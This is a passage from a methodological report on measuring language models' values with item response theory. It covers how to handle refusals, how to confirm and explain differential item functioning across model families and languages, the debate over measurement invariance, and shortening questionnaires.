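Refusals limit what the answers can establish. B's true endorsement rate is 30% if none of its 34 refusals would have been endorsements, and 64% if all of them would have been. A's rate of 60% lies within this range, so we cannot tell from these data whether the item works differently for B. In log-odds, B could be anywhere from 1.25 below A to 0.17 above it.

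Before allowing for sampling error, the range of possible average scores is always as wide as the refusal rate. A 2% refusal rate therefore hardly matters, but a 90% rate makes almost any average possible. For Sonnet 4.6 in Hindi, a topic's average score could be anywhere from 0 to 100.

The range can still show that groups differ if their rates are far enough apart. In Barmettler's study, Mistral Large voted yes on 17% of the referendums in German, where it answered every time. In Romansh it refused 42% of the time and voted yes in 82% of its answers, or about 23 of 28. Counting every refusal as a no gives a Romansh yes rate of about 48%, and counting every refusal as a yes gives about 90%. Even the lower figure is far above 17%, so refusals cannot explain the whole difference between the languages, though poor comprehension of Romansh still could.

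A useful next step is to calculate what share of the refusals would have to have been endorsements for a gap to disappear. In the example, B would match A if 30 of its 34 refusals (88%) had been endorsements. This is true in the example, but an analyst who sees only the replies has to judge whether it is plausible. It might be plausible if B's refusals tend to mention the risks of endorsing obedience.

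When a model family refuses some of the items used to compute its matching score, the score can only be narrowed to a range. Anchor items should therefore be ones that every family nearly always answers. Items that models often refuse can stay in the questionnaire and be tested for bias.

### Ways of treating refusals

Every treatment that gives a single result relies on an assumption about the missing answers. The table applies the main treatments to family B.

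| Treatment | Assumption about refused replies | B's endorsement rate | Gap from A, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | They would have split as the answers did | 45% | 0.59 |
| Keep only items that all models answered | The remaining items represent the trait, and any refusals on them are harmless | 45%, if the item stays | 0.59 |
| Count them as non-endorsement | All would have been rejections | 30% | 1.25 |
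| Count them as the midpoint | Half would have been endorsements | 47% | 0.53 |
| Score refusal as a category | Nothing is missing, because refusal is an answer | 30%, with 36% rejection and 34% refusal | 0.59 between endorsing and rejecting |
| Force a choice | The forced answer is the one that B would have given | 60%, if so | 0, if so |
| Model refusal and stance separately | Refusal does not depend on the would-be answer, given the trait and the general tendency to refuse | 45% | 0.59 |

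**Dropping refusals** is the simplest treatment. It assumes that answers are missing at random, meaning that among models with the same observed characteristics, those that refuse would have answered like those that did not. In the example, this assumption is badly wrong, because 88% of B's refusals would otherwise have been endorsements.

Repeated runs can make refusal look like a smaller problem than it is. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), models simulated 627 women answering a survey about abortion, and only Llama-3.1-8B refused. It refused at least once in three runs for 107 personas but in all three for only 17, so the researchers could keep the other 610. However, if the model answers for a persona in one run and refuses in two, that one answer may not be typical. Refusal also varied strongly with the persona's background. Llama refused at least once for 75.0% of personas whose race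 was "Other" and 8.1% of White personas.

**Keeping only common items** means comparing all models on the same questions. Wightman and colleagues removed eight of their 53 questions because at least one model had refused them in all 20 attempts. They then measured how closely each model's most frequent answers matched those of European survey respondents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Questions answered at least once | Refusals, all 53 questions | Refusals, 45 common questions | Match, full set | Match, common set |
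|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52 | 4.6% | 0.4% | 0.607 | 0.581 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51 | 12.2% | 4.1% | 0.609 | 0.591 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52 | 8.5% | 5.0% | 0.705 | 0.703 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48 | 20.8% | 11.8% | 0.746 | 0.745 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46 | 19.5% | 7.4% | 0.695 | 0.699 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 53 | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.632 | 0.608 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 53 | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0.634 | 0.611 |
| Mistral Large | 53 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.717 | 0.708 |
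| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning | 53 | 11.2% | 11.4% | 0.614 | 0.584 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, medium reasoning | 53 | 9.5% | 8.9% | 0.610 | 0.581 |

When a comparison uses only the questions every model answered, one cautious model can determine which questions remain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered only one of the eight questions outside this common set, so it alone would have removed the other seven. Most of the eight concerned controversial topics or particular institutions, including respondents' left-right position and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. If models differ most on such topics, the common set makes them look more alike than they are.

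Using all 53 questions also has a problem, because different models are then scored on different items. Sonnet's full-set score presumably leaves out the seven questions it never answered. The models that answered every question scored 0.009 to 0.030 lower on the common set, so the removed questions had raised their scores. The gap between Sonnet and GPT-5.5 grew from 0.088 on the full set to 0.118 on the common set.

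Models still refused some of the common questions, because a question stayed in the set if each model answered it at least once. Opus 4.7 refused 11.8% of the time on this set. The study counts formatting failures together with objections to particular topics. Mistral Medium's rate hardly changed on the common questions, which fits formatting failures better than topic objections.

Barmettler also gave a Swiss policy questionnaire to 72 models and excluded four that refused more than a quarter of it, so the results describe models that answer most of the questions. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), a study of the 2024 American presidential election, warns that the models left after such exclusions may not be a random subset. In that study, Claude 3 Haiku declined to give figures for Kamala Harris but gave them for Donald Trump.

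Giving refusals a fixed score can hide a difference as well as create one. When Kashif and colleagues dropped refusals, replies to the social prompts scored 2.16 times as high for North Koreans as for Americans on a list of biased words. Including the refusals lowered the ratio to 1.95, because Llama refused more often for North Koreans and a polite refusal contains few biased words.

For his policy questionnaire, Barmettler replaced missing answers with 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, which pulls strong positions towards the middle. He also tried other values, and the models' average position still differed significantly from that of the Swiss parliament. This check is sensible, but it works best when few answers are missing.

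**Scoring refusal as a category** keeps all the replies. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of the Swedish election, classifies each text on a five-point scale of stance or as a refusal. To include refusals in an item response model, the analyst can use the nominal response model, which does not require the categories to have an order:

P(category k) = exp(aₖθ + cₖ) / Σ exp(aⱼθ + cⱼ)

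Each response category has its own slope aₖ and intercept cₖ. If the slope for refusal lies between those for rejection and endorsement, refusing is typical of models with intermediate levels of the trait. But if only one family refuses, the slope mostly reflects that family's level on the trait and is weak evidence of what refusing means.

**Forcing a choice** with a stricter prompt may recover some missing answers, but some models refuse anyway. Gemini refused 98% of Barmettler's prompts even though they demanded a one-word vote. Forced answers may also differ from free ones. Wachter and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Röttger and colleagues, which found that models gave substantively different answers to the Political Compass when they had to pick an option.

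The analyst should therefore treat the stricter prompt as another framing and give it to every model family, including those that rarely refuse. If it does not change those families' answers, the answers it produces from the other families are more credible, although the prompt may still affect answers that a model would otherwise have refused to give.

### The two-stage model

To fit their two-stage model, Wachter and colleagues collected six language models' open-ended replies to their 105 political statements. The six were GPT-3.5, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and a liberal and a conservative version of each, which the researchers had fine-tuned. Another language model then classified each reply as strong agreement, agreement, disagreement, strong disagreement or "prefer not to answer".

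The first stage estimates the probability of refusing a statement. Writing ξ for a model's general tendency to refuse, to keep it apart from the value trait θ, the formula is

P(refuse) = exp(α(ξ − β)) / (1 + exp(α(ξ − β)))

Here β and α are the statement's location and discrimination on the scale of refusal. The paper prints a minus sign in the denominator of both this formula and the second-stage formula. With that sign, the formula divides by zero at ξ = β and gives negative probabilities when ξ is greater than β. The researchers fitted the models with standard software, so the error probably affects only the printed text.

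The second stage fits the generalized partial credit model to the replies that took a position and estimates how far left or right each language model's answers lie.

| Version | GPT-3.5, refusal rate | Llama 3.2, refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 92.55% | 55.02% |
| Liberal | 0.42% | 3.54% |
| Conservative | 1.66% | 12.56% |

Wachter and colleagues conclude that unmodified models mostly avoid taking a stance, and that earlier studies exaggerated their political bias by forcing them to choose. The refusal rates support the first conclusion, but the classification had no neutral category, so a balanced discussion of both sides may have counted as a refusal.

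The evidence that the base models are politically balanced is weaker. GPT-3.5 took a position on only about eight of the 105 statements per run. Those answers may be a poor guide to how it would answer the other 97, and the second stage cannot recover the missing answers. The fine-tuned versions' answers can't replace them either, because the tuning changed the models' politics as well as their willingness to answer.

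The effective sample is also much smaller than the number of replies suggests. The researchers ran each model 105 times to get 630 replies per statement, following a rule of at least five respondents per item. But those replies come from only two base models and four tuned versions of them. If replies from the same model correlate at 0.9, the 630 replies carry about as much information as seven independent ones. With so few models, a high α may show only that a statement separates the base models from the tuned ones.

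A two-stage analysis with a larger panel could test for DIF in both parts. The analyst first matches models on ξ and checks whether one family refuses an item unusually often, then matches models on θ and compares the remaining answers. Stewart and colleagues did something similar to the first stage with harmful requests, where refusal was the trait itself.

The two stages can also be fitted together, with a correlation between θ and ξ. If models that favour authority tend to refuse more, their refusals then help to estimate θ. Wachter and colleagues fitted the stages separately. A joint fit would still produce the false gap of 0.59 for family B, because B's refusals depend on the answer it would give to the item as well as on θ and ξ.

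### Whether refusal expresses a value

So far we have assumed that a refusal hides an answer the model would otherwise have given, but a model that refuses an item under every prompt may have no such answer. Its refusal may then be the best evidence of what it favours.

Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues (2024), in *CIVICS*, come close to this view. They gave five older chat models 699 statements, collected from sources in several countries, on topics such as immigration and LGBTQI rights. They argue that differences in refusal illustrate cultural differences among developers and among the people who prepare training data over which topics are appropriate to discuss. A developer that trains its models to stay out of disputes about religion has made a choice about values, and that choice affects the answers users get.

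The wording of some refusals supports this. In *Behavioral Coherence*, Llama sometimes replied that it could not promote or condone abortion, and sometimes that it could not offer answers that stigmatised people who had had one. Both reasons are moral, but they suggest different attitudes to abortion.

Models explain other refusals with reasons that have little to do with values. Qwen produced 257 of the 351 refusals that Pistilli and colleagues counted, and its most common explanation was a lack of access to real-time information. The refusals occurred mostly on statements translated into English. German statements led to 77 refusals in English translation and 29 in the original. A model's explanation may not be the real cause, but refusals based on a firm objection to the topic should not depend so much on the language.

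Gemini's drop from 98% to 13% when given the full referendum text raises the same doubt. Gemini may prefer informed voting, but it seems at least as likely that the short prompt resembled the requests for political opinions that its developer had trained it to decline.

Comparing refusals across opposite versions of an item helps to distinguish a rule about a topic from a preference for one side. *Poli-Bias* compares models' replies to paired versions of a prompt. GPT-OSS-120B refused 21.1% of all prompts but refused only one version in 3.8% of pairs. About nine in ten of its refusals therefore covered both versions, which is consistent with a rule against the topic. Qwen3.5-397B refused 10.6% of prompts and refused only one version in 12.2% of pairs, so more than half of its refusals applied to one version only.

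Refusing only one version of a question does not prove that a model has a preference, because the two versions may differ in plausibility. Qwen3.5-397B rejected the premise of only one version in 14.2% of pairs. The researchers suggest that training models to accept hypothetical scenarios might reduce such differences.

Even when a refusal reflects a value, it may not be the value the scale measures. A model's refusal to answer the authority item may reflect a preference for neutrality, or training to avoid questions about children. Adding its refusals to the authority score would then mix two traits.

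### When refusal belongs in the score

The analyst should decide before collecting answers whether refusal is part of the construct. It is part of the construct in a scale of political neutrality or a test of whether a chatbot helps different groups equally. In such a test, dropping Llama's refusals would remove the difference the test is meant to measure. For a scale of support for authority, the analyst should normally leave refusals out and report them separately.

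The analyst can make an exception and include refusal as a category with its own slope if refusals clearly carry information about attitudes to authority. Suppose a model refuses 40% of statements that support obedience and 5% of their reversed versions. Refusal probably reflects the trait if this difference persists across new translations and reworded prompts, and if models that refuse in this way also score lower on the items they answer. The last comparison has to be made within families, because a comparison across families may show only that one developer's models both refuse more and score lower.

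In all other cases, researchers should report two results for each family on every item. These are the refusal rate and the endorsement rate among answers, with the range the endorsement rate could have taken if the model had always answered. Family B refused 34% of the time and endorsed the item in 45% of its answers, with a possible range of 30% to 64%. Kashif and colleagues recommend a similar separation for studies of bias, with a third category for replies that begin with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answer. In their study, Gemma and Mistral never refused the social prompts, but they opened with such a disclaimer in 10 of 120 replies about Americans and one of 120 about North Koreans. Counting those replies as refusals would have created a false difference in refusal rates between the two groups.

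## Confirming a flagged item and finding its cause

A DIF flag shows only that models from two groups answered an item differently at the same matching score. Selective refusal, a mistranslated word and an assigned role can all produce the same result. To call the item biased, the analyst must also show that the cause is something other than the value the item is meant to measure.

The authority item would be biased if one family's models took "authority" to mean expertise, but not if they favoured parental authority more and that topic belonged in the questionnaire.

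Many flags from small panels are chance results or exaggerate a small effect. The analyst should therefore confirm that the difference is real before looking for its cause.

### Replication in knowledge benchmarks

Zheng and Yang tested whether DIF between model families recurs in other models. They used five benchmarks: MMLU and MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). These questions all have right answers, so the item effects are differences in accuracy. Nobody has run a similar test on value items.

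The researchers assigned models to the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral or Phi family by name. They then divided the accounts that had uploaded the models into two halves, keeping all of an account's models in the same half. Each account could contribute up to five models per family.

In each half, the researchers estimated each model family's effect on every item after adjusting for each model's pattern of abilities. The five effects on an item must sum to zero, so they show only which families did better or worse than the others. An item counted as high-DIF if the gap between its highest and lowest family effects was in the top fifth among items of similar difficulty in the same subject.

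To test whether the results replicated, the researchers correlated the family effects across the two halves, counted how many high-DIF items from one half were also high-DIF in the other, and checked whether the same family had the advantage on those items. On every benchmark, all three measures were higher than in any of the 500 random reshufflings (p = 0.002, or 0.030 after correction for 15 tests).

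| Benchmark | Correlation between halves | High-DIF items that were high-DIF again | Of these, same family favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.41 | 31.5% | 56.4% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.59 | 36.1% | 72.5% |
| MMLU | 0.50 | 38.5% | 71.9% |
| HellaSwag | 0.31 | 37.4% | 44.3% |
| WinoGrande | 0.47 | 38.5% | 66.0% |

Family effects are therefore real overall, but the results for single items are much less reliable. Chance alone would make 20% of the high-DIF items high-DIF again. Only 17–28% were high-DIF again with the same family favoured (the product of the last two columns). Some of the others probably fell just below the cut-off, but an analyst who had explained each item's DIF after seeing one half would often have been explaining noise.

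Averages over whole subjects or tasks were much more stable. The researchers picked the groups of items with the most extreme effects for each family in one half, and the effects went in the same direction in the other half in 58 of 60 cases. An analyst of value items could likewise check whether flagged items share a topic, such as religion or upbringing, before trying to explain them one by one.

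Dividing the owners does not make the halves fully independent, because owners in different halves may have fine-tuned the same Llama model, and both versions could inherit its peculiarities. The replication therefore shows that an effect extends beyond one owner's models, but the effect may not appear in the next generation of Llama.

### The blinded comparison of 250 pairs

Zheng and Yang next looked for question features that might explain the effects. From each benchmark they took 50 items that were high-DIF in both halves. They paired each with an item that was high-DIF in neither half, matched on subject or task and of similar difficulty, which gave 250 pairs.

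GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 labelled all 500 questions for ten features, such as negation, wordplay, quantitative reasoning or a need for factual knowledge, without knowing which questions were high-DIF. A feature counted as an explanation only if both models' labels showed a significant difference of at least eight percentage points in the same direction, and that direction held in at least three benchmarks.

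No feature met these conditions. The largest difference was for reasoning about space or time, which GPT-5.5 found 9.6 points less often in the high-DIF items. With GPT-5.4, the difference was only 0.8 points, and neither result was significant after correction.

The comparison could easily have missed a real difference. Suppose an annotator found a feature in only the high-DIF question in 35 of the 250 pairs, and in only the control question in 15. The feature would be eight percentage points more common in high-DIF questions, with a p-value of 0.0066. If none of the other nine features differed, the correction would require a p-value of at most 0.005, so this difference would not count as significant.

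The ten features were also broad, so a single ambiguous word could give one model family an advantage without changing any of the labels. No human experts checked the labels. The two annotators agreed well, but both were models from the same developer and may have made the same mistakes.

Using language models as reviewers is riskier for value items. If GPT models review a questionnaire that compares OpenAI's models with Anthropic's, they may fail to flag a phrase that OpenAI's models consistently misread, because they misread it too. Zheng and Yang avoided this problem because GPT was not among the five families they compared.

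### Whether the flagged items changed the rankings

The researchers also tested whether family effects matter for comparing models. Using models from half of the owners, they kept the 50% of items with the least DIF and weighted them so that each subject and level of easiness counted as much as before. They scored the other owners' models on these items. For comparison, they made 1,000 random selections of items with the same size and composition.

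The overall rankings hardly changed when only the low-DIF items were used. Kendall's rank correlation with the full-benchmark rankings was 0.90 to 0.95, and only 2.5–4.2% of all pairs of models from different families swapped places. Pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped much more often.

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs reversed, low-DIF items | Near-tied pairs reversed, random items | Difference, points |
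|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% | +28.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% | +16.9 |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% | +24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% | +19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

On MMLU-Pro, when two models were nearly tied on the full benchmark, their order there barely predicted their order on the low-DIF items. WinoGrande had no excess of reversals even though its family effects replicated, so confirmed DIF does not necessarily affect a ranking.

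Only part of the excess comes from differences between families. Near-tied models from the same family also reversed about 10 points more often than under random selection on the first four benchmarks. The excess was 7 to 18 points larger for models from different families. The size of the excess also depended on how the researchers adjusted for ability. With a different estimation method, the excess on MMLU fell from 24.4 to 9.2 points.

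The reversals also don't show that the low-DIF ranking is correct. If two models tie on the full benchmark and one leads by two points on the low-DIF half, it must trail by about two points on the other half, so both halves differ from the full result by about the same amount. When the researchers replaced the low-DIF items on MMLU with matched items from outside that set, 43.0% of the near-tied pairs reversed, similar to the 40.7% for the low-DIF items.

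Selecting by DIF may also have changed which abilities the benchmarks measured. The researchers looked for replacement items that drew on closely similar abilities, but on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard they found them for less than 0.3% of the low-DIF items by weight. They therefore warn that their results do not justify removing items. In a value questionnaire, selecting by DIF could similarly drop a topic without anyone noticing.

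### Words associated with DIF in school tests

*Finding Words Associated with DIF* attempts to trace DIF to the wording of individual items. The researchers trained a language model to predict, from the text alone, how far an item favoured one group of pupils over another of equal ability. They did this for eight pairs of groups, including girls and boys, and pupils with and without disabilities. They then used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the words in the text, to find the words that contributed most.

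The items' text explained 32% of the variation for DIF between girls and boys but only 4% for DIF between Native American and White pupils, the comparison with the least data. Words such as "narrator", "summarize" and "feelings" favoured girls, while "growth", "decay" and "rounded" favoured boys.

Most of these words belong to subjects the tests should cover. The researchers suggest that girls may write better than boys with the same total score. Writing items are a minority of the test, so they show up as having DIF, even though writing is part of what the test measures. Other words may point to faults in the items. Items with names such as "John", "Karen" and "Aaron" tended to favour White pupils, and an item that mentioned dog walks favoured pupils without disabilities, perhaps because some disabled pupils cannot walk a dog.

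A word can contribute strongly to a prediction of DIF without causing it. For example, the phrase "read the following story" may predict DIF because one group is better at reading stories, in which case deleting the phrase would not remove the DIF. Some of the highest-ranked words were uninformative ones such as "a" and "is". The results also depended partly on chance in training. When the researchers trained their preferred model twice with different random starting points, the word contributions correlated at only 0.60.

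The researchers also replaced influential words with an unknown-word marker. The resulting change in the prediction correlated with the word's estimated contribution at 0.95 for words favouring girls and 0.71 for words favouring boys, which shows that SHAP described the prediction model fairly well. Testing whether the words affected pupils would require giving pupils the revised items. That would be slow and expensive in schools but is easy with language models.

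### Contested content in value items

Writers of the school tests followed fairness guidelines against angering, offending or upsetting pupils. An upsetting topic is a distraction in a mathematics test, but a questionnaire about religious or sexual values cannot follow that rule because it measures disagreement about those topics. Developers also train models specifically on such topics, so these items are especially likely to show DIF between model families.

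Whether a topic's items are flagged depends on what share of the questionnaire covers that topic. Suppose a questionnaire has ten equally discriminating items on authority, seven about the state and three about parents. Model families A and B agree about the state, but B favours parental authority more, which adds 0.8 to its log-odds on the parental items. With the median difference between the families as the anchor, the parental items are flagged at +0.8. If seven items were about parents and three about the state, the median would be 0.8 and the state items would be flagged at −0.8, even though the models' values had not changed.

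Before testing for DIF, the analyst therefore needs a written list of the topics the value includes and the share of items each should have. Test designers call this a blueprint. Without one, the analyst can easily call a topic irrelevant because a favoured model scores badly on it.

If parental authority is in the blueprint, the analyst can repeat the test after matching the models on separate scores for parents and the state. If an item no longer shows DIF, the earlier result probably reflected the difference between topics. If it still shows DIF, it needs further investigation. With only three parental items, however, the parental matching score would be very imprecise.

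### Repeating the test on unseen models

To confirm a flag, the analyst should test the item on models that played no part in flagging it. Before collecting the new answers, the analyst fixes the wording, the anchor items, the expected direction of the effect and the smallest effect that would matter. Only the flagged items need testing, so if there are five, a Bonferroni correction sets the threshold at 0.05/5, or 0.01, which is far less strict than the threshold for testing all 60 items.

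The choice of new models depends on the claim. New releases from OpenAI and Anthropic can confirm a difference between those two developers, but a claim about Chinese and American developers has to be tested on model families that the first analysis did not include, because more models from the same families would add little new information.

Splitting a small panel in half is a poor substitute for finding new models. The chance of detecting a log odds ratio of 0.88 is about 57% with 60 independent models per group, but about 33% with 30. A real effect of this size would therefore be significant in both halves only about one time in nine.

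For the same reason, a non-significant result in the new models does not refute a flag, and even a real effect will usually shrink. An interval of −0.2 to 0.2 would be good evidence that the original flag was a chance result, or that the newer models no longer behave the same way. Retesting the original models, if they are still available, can help distinguish these explanations.

### Reviewing the item blind

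Next, people who know the subject and the languages should review the flagged items. The analyst mixes these with unflagged items on the same topics and with similar locations, and hides the results from the reviewers. The reviewers mark ambiguous terms, second topics, loaded words and unclear answer options, and say whether each item belongs to the value in the blueprint.

The unflagged items show how often reviewers find faults in sound questions. If reviewers call six of ten flagged items ambiguous and five of ten unflagged ones, ambiguity is a weak explanation for the flags.

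Reviewers should also look at features unrelated to the topic. In *GYROval*, the second option averages 73 characters, against 68 for the first, and contains nearly twice as many hedging expressions. Because the second option is usually the emancipative or secular choice, a model family trained to prefer cautious answers could look more emancipative or secular than it is.

### Changing one feature at a time

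The review identifies features of the item that may cause its DIF, and an experiment can then test them. The analyst changes one feature, gives the old and new versions to the same models, and checks whether the gap between the families changes. If both families' responses shift equally, the change has altered the item's location but doesn't explain its DIF.

Suppose A and B have the same average score on the anchor items, but B endorses the authority item more often. The table shows made-up results for the original item and five variations.

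| Version of the item | Family A | Family B | Gap, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 69% | 0.80 |
| "Authority" becomes "the people in charge" | 55% | 57% | 0.08 |
| "Agree" and "disagree" become "accept" and "reject" | 44% | 64% | 0.82 |
| "Children" becomes "young people" | 53% | 72% | 0.82 |
| The model advises a parent | 47% | 67% | 0.83 |
| "Should" becomes "ought to" | 52% | 70% | 0.77 |

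Only replacing "authority" closes the gap. The last row is a control that shows how much the gap moves under a rewording that should not matter. The new answer labels lower endorsement in both families but do not change the gap, so the original labels do not cause the DIF.

The analyst should try at least two substitutes for "authority", since "the people in charge" may change the meaning in some other way. Adding the suspect word to an item without DIF also helps. If B's endorsement rises when "Citizens should obey the people in charge" becomes "Citizens should obey authority", the word is probably causing the DIF. If it doesn't rise, the cause may be the combination of "authority" and "children", and the analyst would have to vary both.

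If the analyst changes only one word of the flagged item, the anchor items can stay as they were. A new role or set of answer labels may affect every item, so the analyst has to apply it to the anchors too. Otherwise, a general shift in the models' answers will look like a change in the flagged item's DIF.

Rewording can also make answers more erratic. *GYROval* cites work by Nguyen and Ahmad in which restoring the original survey wording cut the noise-to-signal ratio of their most unstable item from 1.45 to 0.95. Erratic answers can narrow a gap without removing its cause. If both families answered a confusing new version at random half of the time, A would stay at 50% and B would fall from 69% to about 60%, which would halve the gap. The analyst should check that each model answers the new version as consistently as the old one.

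| Possible cause | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The effect is close to zero in new models | A similar effect in new models |
| Ambiguous term | Clearer substitutes close the gap | The gap survives every substitute |
| Translation fault | Independent translations remove the gap | They reproduce it |
| Option label | New labels on all items close the gap | The gap is the same with new labels |
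| Order, length or hedging of options | Swapping or equalising the options closes the gap | The gap follows the content of the option |
| Sensitive word | A neutral word reduces selective refusals and the gap | Refusals and the gap stay the same |
| Assigned role | The gap appears in one role only, with anchors in the same role | The gap is the same in every role |
| Memorised wording | The gap appears only with the published wording | New paraphrases reproduce it |
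| Narrower topic within the value | Other items on the topic show the same gap | They show no gap |

Models may well have memorised the wording of a familiar questionnaire. According to *GYROval*, researchers have found the Portrait Values Questionnaire and a standard personality questionnaire in models' training data. One model family's training data may contain an item alongside typical answers more often than another's.

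Most of the causes in the table are separate from the value being measured. The last one is part of that value if the blueprint includes the topic, in which case an item whose DIF has that cause is not biased. If no change closes the gap and no other item shares it, the analyst should report the DIF as unexplained and decide separately whether to keep the item.

### The dispute over strict invariance

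Political scientists and survey methodologists disagree about how much a failed invariance test matters. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, argue that methodologists overstate the problem. Such tests often fail because countries differ in their average answers and the answer scale has fixed ends, even if people everywhere understand the items the same way.

The authority item shows how this can happen. With a = 1.5 and b = 0, a group with an average trait of 0 endorses it half of the time, and near that average the endorsement rate rises by 0.375 per unit of the trait. In a group with an average of 2, the rate is 95% and rises by only 0.07 per unit. A linear factor analysis would give the second group a much smaller loading and indicate a failure of invariance, although a and b are the same in both groups.

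Welzel and colleagues conclude that non-invariance is weak evidence of a difference in understanding and does little harm to an index's relationships with other variables. Welzel (2016) had already complained in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* that researchers reject indices for lacking internal coherence even when those indices are strongly related to the outcomes they should predict.

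The disagreement is partly about what a value score is. On the reflective view, a value causes the answers, so items that measure it should correlate. On the formative view, the items define the score, much as rent and food prices define a cost-of-living index without having to rise together. Sokolov (2021), in *Comparability of Formative Measures*, points out that the conventional methods cannot test formative measures, because these do not need strong correlations between items.

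In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) reject both the formative account of values and the statistical argument. They argue that factor analysis for ordered categories can deal with the ends of the scale. Item response models can too, and would correctly find no DIF in the authority item above. They also give two examples in which a violation of invariance distorts the conclusions.

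*Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, another reply, accepts that factor analysis can mislead when the data violate its assumptions. But it uses simulations and World Values Survey data to argue that an index can correlate with other variables as expected and still be biased. For example, if a habit of agreeing raises scores on two questionnaires, the scores will correlate even if the values they measure are unrelated. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) answered the critics in *Against the Mainstream*, repeating that non-invariance is an artefact of different averages on closed scales and offering a mathematical proof.

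How much item bias matters for language models depends on the comparison. Suppose the true averages of many model families have a standard deviation of 1, and item bias adds a random error to each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A correlation of 0.70 between the true averages and some outcome would fall only to 0.63, which few researchers would notice, but about 15% of pairs of families would be ranked in the wrong order. This much bias is tolerable when studying whether authority scores predict behaviour across many families, but not when asking which of two developers' models favours authority more.

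Most comparisons of language models are of the second type, so Meuleman and colleagues' position suits them better. The analyst should test the items for DIF before comparing averages, using a method that accounts for answers bunching at the ends of the scale. Welzel and colleagues' warning still applies to linear tests, especially because models often give nearly unanimous answers on topics such as discrimination.

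If a researcher defines the authority score as a formative index, DIF in one item no longer shows that the item is faulty, because the other items are not evidence of how models should answer it. A mistranslated item would still distort the total, but the researcher would have to find it by reviewing its content and changing its wording, rather than by matching.

A researcher who would rather use relationships with outside variables needs evidence that these relationships exist for language models, and so far they look weak. *GYROval* cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which the values attributed to models correlated at only about 0.1 to 0.3 with the models' ratings of corresponding actions, and some correlations were negative or not significant. It also cites Kovač and colleagues, who found correlations below 0.3 between models' expressed values and their behaviour in a donation task.

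## Removing items and building the shorter instrument

A 60-item questionnaire is expensive to repeat whenever a developer releases a new model. The design costed earlier takes 7,200 calls per model, and a 12-item version would take 1,440. The order of work matters when shortening it:

1. Screen every item for DIF between languages, framings and model families, and confirm the flags.
2. Repair or drop the items with confirmed DIF, or score them separately for each group.
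3. Re-estimate the item parameters and matching scores, and test the remaining items again.
4. Select the items for the short form.
5. Test the short form on models, languages and families that played no part in the earlier steps.

The analyst has to plan the final test of the shorter questionnaire first, because it needs data that nobody has used yet. This is difficult with a small panel. Holding out two of eight families would leave six, too few for a permutation test between two equal groups to reach significance. It is usually better to develop the questionnaire on all eight families and test it on models released afterwards. Holding out a language is easier, since the analyst can select items in three languages and check whether they also work in a fourth.

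### Dropping, rewriting or freeing an item

An analyst who has confirmed DIF in an item has four options. One is to "free" the item, which means estimating its parameters separately for each group. Health researchers also call this splitting.

| Treatment | Advantage | Cost | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the item | Scoring stays simple | Less precision, and perhaps a lost topic | No rewording helps, and other items cover the topic |
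| Rewrite it | The topic stays | Another round of testing | The cause is a word, a translation or an answer label |
| Free its parameters | The wording stays, and the item still ranks models within each group | It no longer helps to compare the groups | The groups are fixed, such as languages |
| Keep it unchanged | The content stays | The DIF stays in the total score | The DIF is trivial, or comes from a topic that the questionnaire should cover |

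Dropping an item does little harm when many others remain. *State of the psychometric methods*, an article on health questionnaires, tested 51 depression items for DIF between men and women and flagged three. Two were about crying, and women endorsed them more often than equally depressed men did. Content experts saw a good reason for this difference and recommended setting the crying items aside. Dropping an item from a short scale does more harm. *A Rasch analysis of the Burnout Assessment Tool (BAT)* warns that deleting an item loses precision as well as information about an aspect of burnout that the developers considered important.

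Many suspicious items have repairable faults. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 benchmark items to find those on which stronger models were less likely to match the reference answer. Of the 874 items they flagged, 81% had a wrong reference answer or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. These figures are partly circular, because strong models' disagreement with the reference answer influenced both the flags and the judgments about which items were faulty. But Land and Bikel also inspected flagged items by hand and found recurring faults, including errors that newer benchmarks had copied from older ones.

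Value items can be scored in the wrong direction even though they have no right answers. If models that score high on the other authority items tend to reject one item, the analyst should check, before deleting it, whether someone forgot to reverse its scoring.

Freeing an item keeps it in the questionnaire but gives it a separate location in each language. Suppose an item with a discrimination of 1.5 has a location of 0 in English and −0.8 in Chinese because of its translation. Endorsement rates of 50% in English and 77% in Chinese then indicate the same trait level, 0. The item still helps to rank models within each language. But it can't be used to test whether models favour authority more in Chinese, because the separate locations absorb any gap between the languages, including a real difference in values.

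*Adjusting for cross-cultural differences in computer-adaptive tests of quality of life* used country-specific parameters to avoid dropping items. *Two-sided receptivity to conversational AI agents in online dating* (2026), a survey of people in two languages, found two items with DIF between the language versions. Refitting the model with separate parameters for those items in each language left the other parameters essentially unchanged. The paper recommends either using separate parameters for both items or comparing the versions only on the rest, and notes as a limitation that the English version had just 232 records.

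For value questionnaires, language-specific parameters are more practical than family-specific ones. The researcher knows the languages in advance, but new model families keep appearing, and a new family has no parameters of its own.

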